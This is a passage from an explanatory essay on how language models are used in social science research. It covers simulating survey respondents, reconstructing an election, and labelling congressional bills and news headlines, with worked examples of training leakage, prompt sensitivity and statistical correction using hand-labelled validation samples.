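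Suchecki and Florès also estimated the average answer that real people with the attributes in each description would give. Real people's own answers correlated only 0.44 with this average, because people with the same attributes disagree about a lot. Gemini's answers correlated 0.59 with it and GPT-5-mini's 0.55, so the simulated respondents were closer to the average answer than the real ones were.

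If a model knows nothing about a person except what the description implies, then

correlation with the person ≈ correlation with the typical answer × 0.44

This gives 0.26 for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, close to the 0.28 and 0.26 that Suchecki and Florès measured. Even a model that always gave exactly the typical answer would reach only 0.44. The description leaves out most of what makes a person's answer differ from other people's, so no model could supply it.

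A simulated answer is therefore evidence of how a model pictures a typical group member. That picture may be accurate for the group and still wrong about most of its members. Simulated answers also make members of a group look too similar. Differences in respondents' descriptions accounted for 19% of the variation in the human answers. In the simulated answers, they produced variation equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini, so the models exaggerated the differences between kinds of people. Asking the same question again didn't restore the missing variety, since the variation between repeated answers was only 12% as large as the human variation that the descriptions left unexplained.

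Suppose party members' ratings of a policy follow a bell curve with an average of 60 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. About 34% of members would rate it below 50. If a simulation of the party had the same average but a standard deviation of 10, only about 16% of simulated members would. A party leader relying on the simulation would get the average right but underestimate the opposition by about half.

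The numbers in this example are invented, but models do produce spreads this narrow. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested three recent models on American political surveys, describing each respondent by demographics, party and ideology. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, answered only one of the surveys. The standard deviation of its answers within each party was 0.41 times the human one, and party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation as it did among real people. The two open models had the same problem to a lesser degree, so more advanced models don't necessarily avoid it. As in the previous section, the simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues were also too strongly correlated.

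The pattern also holds outside America and Europe. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 simulate 2,012 people in Singapore answering 27 questions about immigration and ethics. The simulated averages were moderately accurate, but the answers varied too little. Lam and colleagues also mapped the answers, placing those chosen by the same people close together, and the simulated map looked little like the real one. Asking all the questions in a single prompt was nearly seven times faster than asking a few at a time, as most studies do, and the results were at least as good.

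Errors of this kind matter most when researchers study what predicts an opinion. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš et al., 2026) cites a study in which simulated averages matched a survey, but nearly half of the regression coefficients differed significantly from those estimated from the survey. About a third of those that differed had the opposite sign, so an attribute that made people warmer towards a group seemed to make them colder.

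### Elections, products and experiments

The method does better when a researcher needs only averages. Neruda and colleagues used it to reconstruct the Czech parliamentary election of 2021. Using prompts in Czech, they gave OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 ten details about each of 3,880 survey respondents, including age, education, region, income and interest in politics, but not party. The models estimated the probability that each person had voted and, if so, for which party. Someone with a 60% chance of voting and a 50% chance of choosing a party if they voted added 0.3 of a vote to its total. Adding up probabilities in this way lets errors about individuals cancel out, as long as they don't all lean the same way.

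The best results were off by about 2.5 percentage points per party, about as accurate as the late opinion polls. But the models were trained on text from after the election, and GPT-4.1 was off by only 0.5 points when asked for the result directly. Accurate totals are therefore weak evidence that a model predicted the votes from the profiles.

The relations between parties are more informative. In GPT-4o's estimates, people more likely to vote for ANO, a populist party, also tended to be more likely to vote for the far-right SPD (a correlation of 0.65) and less likely to vote for an alliance of liberal and centrist parties (−0.81). This matched how voters moved between parties during the campaign in a separate panel survey. The models could still have learned these blocs from political journalism. Neruda and colleagues call elections an easy case because so many articles describe who votes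 for whom, and they suggest testing trust in institutions or belief in conspiracy theories next.

Market researchers have had some success too. Suchecki and Florès describe a system that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. Simulated customers say in their own words whether they would buy a product, and the system converts each reply into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 product surveys, it ranked products by people's intention to buy about 90% as reliably as a repeat of the survey would have. The spread of ratings was also realistic, so asking a model for a bare number may cause some of the uniformity in other studies. Wang cites a study in which GPT-4 predicted the effects found in 70 American survey experiments. Both results concern averages, such as a product's average appeal or an experiment's average effect, and don't require the model to get any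 individual right.

### Agents built from interviews

If descriptions leave out most of what makes people different, one remedy is to describe people in more detail. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave models what Americans had said about themselves in long interviews or surveys and had the models predict those people's answers to other questions. The predictions matched people's answers 82% to 86% as often as people gave the same answers when asked again two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a score of 85% means the model correctly predicted 68% of that person's answers. The interviews also narrowed the gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups.

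This is the best evidence that a simulated respondent can stand for a particular person, but a high match rate can come partly from easy questions. If 80% of people say yes to something, a model that always says yes will be right 80% of the time without telling any two people apart. Always giving the common answer does not raise the correlation between the model's answers and people's. In 19 preregistered studies that Suchecki and Florès cite, the answers of models built from detailed data about individuals had an average correlation of about 0.2 with those individuals' own answers. Kumagae and Kaneko note that Park and colleagues themselves warn that such agents can predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes are related across the sample.

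*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compared two ways of simulating survey respondents' attitudes to retirement. Some models received only demographic facts about a person, while others also received the person's other survey answers. The models given survey answers responded with more variety, and only they reproduced effects that depend on three factors at once. Demographic facts alone were enough to reproduce the simpler effects.

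These methods need an interview or a long questionnaire from every person they simulate, so they can't replace a survey, but they can extend one by estimating how the same people would answer questions they weren't asked.

### Adding differences at random

Bang and colleagues tried to make simulated respondents less uniform without interviewing anyone. The usual remedies are to make a model's answers more random, tell it to avoid stereotypes or add a backstory. On one of the open models, Qwen 3.8 27B, these mostly made respondents inconsistent. Real people who answered the same survey ten days apart switched to the opposite side of an issue 8% of the time. The simulated respondents switched 15% to 18% of the time, even though nothing had happened that could explain the change.

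Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated respondent lasting traits, drawn at random: a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and departures from the party line on particular issues. For example, a strong Democrat might be somewhat more conservative on climate policy than most people with similar politics. Respondents with little interest in politics departed from the party line more often, in line with Converse's finding that few ordinary voters hold consistent ideologies. The researchers then adjusted the answers to match real percentages for each party.

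With Qwen, these respondents changed sides 7% of the time. In all six combinations of open model and survey, their answers matched the real pattern of opinions more closely than those from other methods with similarly stable answers, but less closely than a second sample of real people did. With GPT-6.1-Sol the gains were partial. After adjustment to the party percentages, simply telling the model that real people often hold mixed views worked better.

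The method makes a simulated public more realistic as a whole but adds no information about individuals. A random draw determines which simulated Democrats depart from the party line on the climate, so the simulation can't identify the real Democrats who do. The simulated respondents also still react more strongly than real people. In a real experiment on news coverage of public spending, an article's framing moved opinions by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Ordinary simulated respondents, again using Qwen, moved by 0.64, and those made with the new method moved by 0.39 to 0.48. A campaign that tested its messages on the improved respondents could therefore expect an effect four to five times as large as the real one.

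## Labels for bills and headlines

Besides simulating people who answer questions, a language model can label thousands of texts that a researcher has collected but has no time to go through. Each label associates a text with a concept, such as a bill with health policy. These labels are easier to check than most of the associations discussed so far, because the researcher can read the bill.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) explain in *Large Language Models* how economists can use models this way without drawing false conclusions, using descriptions of bills in the US Congress and news headlines about publicly traded companies as examples. In what they call a prediction problem, the researcher uses the text to predict something outside it, such as whether a bill will pass. The prediction is misleading if the model's training data already included the outcome. In an estimation problem,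 the model measures something in the text, such as a bill's topic, and the researcher relates it to something else, such as the sponsor's party. Here the results can mislead if the model's errors follow a pattern.

### Predicting an outcome the model has read

Training leakage occurs when a model's training text contains the data a researcher is testing it on. In a hypothetical example, a model predicts the outcomes of 10,000 old bills and gets 80% right. It had read about the outcomes of 4,000 of them and gets 95% of those right, but only 70% of the other 6,000. A researcher who wants to use the model on next year's bills should expect 70% accuracy, because nobody has written about their outcomes yet. But the researcher sees only the 80%, and can't separate the two groups without knowing what the model has read.

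To see whether this happens in practice, Ludwig and colleagues had GPT-4o predict whether 10,000 bills from 1973 to 2016 passed the House and the Senate, using only the bills' descriptions. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so a program that always predicted failure would have been right more often, 92.6% and 94.0% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions still contained some information, since it predicted passage for 19.8% of the bills that passed the House and 3.1% of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 6.

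They then gave GPT-4o the first half of each description and asked for the rest. It reproduced 344 of the 10,000 descriptions exactly. It also completed 60 of 10,000 headlines from 2019 word for word. Some of these could be lucky guesses, because bill descriptions often end in stock phrases such as "and for other purposes". But one headline ended with an analyst's new price target of 62 for a video game company, which is hard to guess. Telling GPT-4o to ignore anything after the date of the bill or headline hardly helped. It still reproduced 330 descriptions, and the number of headlines rose to 73.

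The completions show that GPT-4o had read some of the descriptions, and it may have read many others without memorising them. They don't show that it had read the outcomes. Ludwig and colleagues attribute its accuracy to leakage, but a description can also hint at a bill's chances, since a bill to rename a post office probably passes more easily than one to rewrite the tax code. They also cite clearer evidence of leakage from Sarkar and Vafa, who had Llama 2 predict the risks facing companies using their calls with investors from September to November 2019. More than a quarter of its answers mentioned Covid-19, which nobody on those calls could have known about.

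The safest remedy is to test a model only on documents that are newer than it is. This works for models with published weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, because anyone can download them and they then stay fixed. A model published in March 2025 can't have learned from a headline written that April. The remedy also works for models trained only on text up to a known date. It doesn't work for models that companies offer only online, because outsiders don't know what is in the training text and the company can change the model at any time. Ludwig and colleagues cite a study in which the same prompts to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month, though OpenAI had announced no change.

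A researcher can also use documents that were never public, such as the case notes behind decisions to release defendants before trial. Another option is to draw a random sample from a complete collection, such as every economics paper from 2000 to 2020. The model's score on the sample is a fair estimate of its score on the whole collection, whatever it has read. In the invented example, though, that score is the 80%, which is correct for the old bills but too high for next year's.

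### How results change with the model and the prompt

For the estimation problem, Ludwig and colleagues had four OpenAI models label the bills by topic, with prompts that differed in small ways. Some asked for a different format, while others told the model to act as an expert or to think step by step. For each combination of model and prompt, they estimated how a bill's topic was related to its sponsor's party and to the chamber where it began. The table shows the range of the estimates, leaving out the lowest and highest 5%.

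| Difference in share of bills on the topic (percentage points) | Low estimate | Median | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health: Democratic sponsors minus others | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Government operations: Democratic sponsors minus others | −1.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Defence: Senate minus House | −1.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Public lands and water: Senate minus House | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Every estimate in the table's range for public lands would lead to the same conclusion. For health, the largest estimate is five times the smallest, and for government operations even the sign depends on the model and prompt. Statistical significance also varied.

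The results for headlines were less stable. Five models, each with nine prompts, labelled headlines as good, bad or neutral news for the company, and the researchers related the labels to the company's share returns over the next ten days. The coefficient for good news ranged from −1.58 to 1.19, again without the extremes, compared with an average return of 0.59. The regressions also included the model's rating of how big the news was, so this coefficient measures only part of the relation between good news and returns, and its sign alone means little. But a researcher who tried only one model and one prompt would have reported one of the 45 coefficients without knowing the others.

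Choosing the most accurate model doesn't solve the problem, because the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows this with a simulated study of whether a new antibiotic causes a side effect. Three imaginary labellers read 10,000 patient records. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on the log-odds scale.

| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
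|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly misses the side effect in patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly misses it in patients who didn't | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller gives the estimate closest to the drug's true risk. The other two are almost equally accurate, but one makes the drug look far safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous.

Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight models in place of the human labellers. One was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American first- and second-graders, which had found an effect size of 0.44 using essay grades from trained people. The models' grades always gave a positive and significant effect, but a smaller one, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose grades correlated best with the human grades did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. The other study, of Russian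 state television, had found that news reports mentioned Russian officials more often in connection with good economic news than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this result.

Two studies are too few to show how common such changes are. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, with at least five prompts for each task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the human and the model labels. One hypothesis, for example, was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant effect for 26% of the hypotheses that had none in the human labels. When the human labels did show an effect, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues combine these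 error rates into a single risk of 31%, which was about the lowest of any model. The smallest models had a risk of 50%, close to the 53% for random labels.

Some of these changes are less serious than they sound, because a few different labels can change whether a result is significant when it is close to the threshold. The risk was highest near the threshold, at about 70%, but it stayed considerable far from it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and risk fell as models got larger, so it is probably lower for current ones. However, the gains were shrinking. In the Llama family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk by only 5 percentage points.

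A researcher who wants a particular result can usually get it by choosing among the models and prompts. Such choices could produce a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses that had none, and reverse 68% of the real effects. Readers of the finished paper would not notice, because each choice looks reasonable by itself.

A particular rewording of a prompt can change a result substantially, but no style of prompt reliably protects against errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) rewrote a prompt several ways without changing its meaning, and rearranging the clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions. Baumann and colleagues found that the type of prompt, such as whether it was detailed or included examples, explained less than 1% of the variation in risk that they could account for.

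### Correcting the labels

A researcher can estimate a model's errors from a validation sample, a small set of texts that people have also labelled, and then subtract them. For the share of texts with a given label, the formula is

corrected share = model's share of all texts − (model's share of the sample − people's share of the sample)

Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 bills as health bills. Researchers then draw another 500 at random from the same collection and read them. The model marks 32% of these as health bills and the researchers mark 26%, so the model's figure is 6 points too high. The corrected share is 30 − 6 = 24%.

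The share of bills the model marked was 2 points higher in the sample than in the whole collection, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many health bills. The readers' 26% is therefore probably a little high too, so the formula lowers it by 2 points.

The same subtraction works for differences between groups. In the next table, six in ten bills have Democratic sponsors, about the same as in the real data, but the other figures are invented.

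| Share marked as health bills | Democratic sponsors | Republican sponsors | Difference | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 10,000 bills | 36% | 21% | 15 | 30% |
| Model, sample of 500 | 38% | 23% | 15 | 32% |
| People, sample of 500 | 30% | 20% | 10 | 26% |
| Corrected | 28% | 18% | 10 | 24% |

The model overcounted by 8 points for Democrats and 3 for Republicans, perhaps because it associates Democrats with health care, so a third of the apparent difference between the parties was model error. If it had overcounted by 6 points for both, the difference would have been right without any correction. Ludwig and colleagues make the same correction with regressions. They regress the model's labels on the sponsor's party, regress the model's errors in the sample on party, and subtract the second coefficient from the first.

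They tested this by simulation, since trained people had already labelled all the bills by topic. In each round they drew 5,000 bills and used the human labels for only 250. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true figure 95% of the time. With GPT-5-nano's uncorrected labels, the intervals contained it a median of 78% of the time across topics, prompts and comparisons, and less than 39% of the time in the worst twentieth of cases. After correction the median was 93%, about the same for all four models. So whether the answer could be trusted no longer depended on the model, though a better model still gave a more precise answer.

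### When the model's labels are worth adding

Since the researcher has to read some bills anyway, the 26% from the readers alone is also a valid estimate. The corrected figure is only better if it is more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its variance, which for this example is

p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the model's share of all bills (0.30), n is the number of bills (10,000), m is the sample size (500), b is the model's average error (0.06) and d is the share of the sample on which the model and the readers disagree. The first term is tiny because n is large, so the result depends almost entirely on d.

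The readers' 26% has a margin of error of ±3.8 points. The corrected 24% has a margin of ±2.9 points if the model and the readers disagree on 10% of the sample, and ±4.0 points if they disagree on 20%. For the same number of bills read, the corrected estimate is more precise only when they disagree on less than about 18% of the sample.

A weight removes most of this danger. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* describes a version that uses only part of the correction, and in the notation of the example *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) amounts to

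people's share of the sample + w × (model's share of all texts − model's share of the sample)

With w = 1, the estimate is the earlier 24%, and with w = 0 it is the readers' 26%. The more closely the model's labels match the readers', the higher the best weight. When the two disagree on 20% of bills, the best weight is about 0.5, which gives 25% with a margin of ±3.3 points, more precise than the readers' estimate alone. A well-chosen weight never makes the estimate less precise than the human sample. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that researchers can also gain precision by keeping the model's probabilities instead of only its top answer, so that a bill the model assigns a 55% probability of being about health doesn't count the same as one at 99%.

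Precision remains a problem for small effects. The real difference between Democrats and others in health bills was only about 1 point. With 500 hand-read bills, even a model that disagreed with the readers on 5% of them would leave a margin of roughly ±4 points on that difference. The corrected result would be unbiased but too imprecise to show which party sponsors more health bills.

This may partly explain why Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic about correction. In their tests it brought false positives down to about the intended 5%, but it missed far more real effects than uncorrected labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model led to the fewest wrong conclusions, with a risk of about 20%. Ludwig and colleagues, by contrast, found that with 250 human labels the corrected estimate was always closer to the truth on average than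 the estimate from the human labels alone. The first study counts wrong conclusions about significance, while the second measures the size of the error. Bill topics are also probably easier for a model to label than political ideology, which was among the worst tasks for Baumann and colleagues. Correction should help when the labels are easy for a model, but reading more texts may be a better use of effort when they are difficult.

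### A random sample and a trusted reader

The correction assumes that the hand-read texts are a random sample of the texts in question. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the model's bias cancels in the subtraction only if the model's average on the sample and its average on the whole collection estimate the same quantity. If the researchers read only bills from the 1990s, they would learn how the model errs on that decade's language. If they read only the bills that were hardest for the model, they would overestimate its errors. Oversampling hard cases is fine as long as the researchers know each text's chance of selection and adjust for it.

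It also assumes that the human reading is the right one. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. For each of 14 political science studies, they labelled 100 texts themselves and had 13 models label the same texts. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the coders, and clearer instructions increased agreement among both models and coders.

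The three coders weren't experts on all 14 subjects and wrote most of the instructions from the published articles, so they may have disagreed more than the original researchers would have. But the pattern held for three studies with the original, more detailed instructions. Such disagreement affects the correction, which moves the estimate towards the labels of whoever reads the sample. If another careful reader had found 30% health bills in the sample instead of 26%, the corrected share would be 30 − (32 − 30) = 28%, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either reader. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to find unclear texts, improving the instructions, and then reporting a range to reflect the remaining disagreement.

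For some concepts, researchers may not trust any reading. They could define such a concept as whatever a certain model returns, but Ludwig and colleagues point out that the next model would return something else. Scales of how conservative senators are come close to having this problem. Simulated surveys don't have it, because researchers can question some real people and use their answers to correct the simulated ones in the same way.

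### Correct labels and the world

A validation sample can show whether labels match the text, but not whether the text is accurate. In the original study of Russian television, for example, Rozenas and Stukal estimated that reports of good economic news were about 24 percentage points more likely than reports of bad news to credit or blame Russian officials. Two of the eight models gave the opposite result, so anyone who repeated the study with a model would need to correct its labels.

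Suppose someone did this with a large random sample and readers who agreed on every report, and again got 24 points. That would be strong evidence about how the broadcaster presents the news, which is what Rozenas and Stukal wanted to know. It would be almost no evidence that officials had caused the good news, because a state broadcaster has reason to credit them either way. It also wouldn't show that viewers believed the coverage.

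Reading more reports would narrow the margin of error around the 24 points, but it wouldn't answer either question. A researcher would have to ask viewers what they believed. To judge whether the officials deserved the credit, the researcher would need evidence that didn't come from the broadcaster, such as whether the good news came when officials changed a policy or when the price of oil rose.
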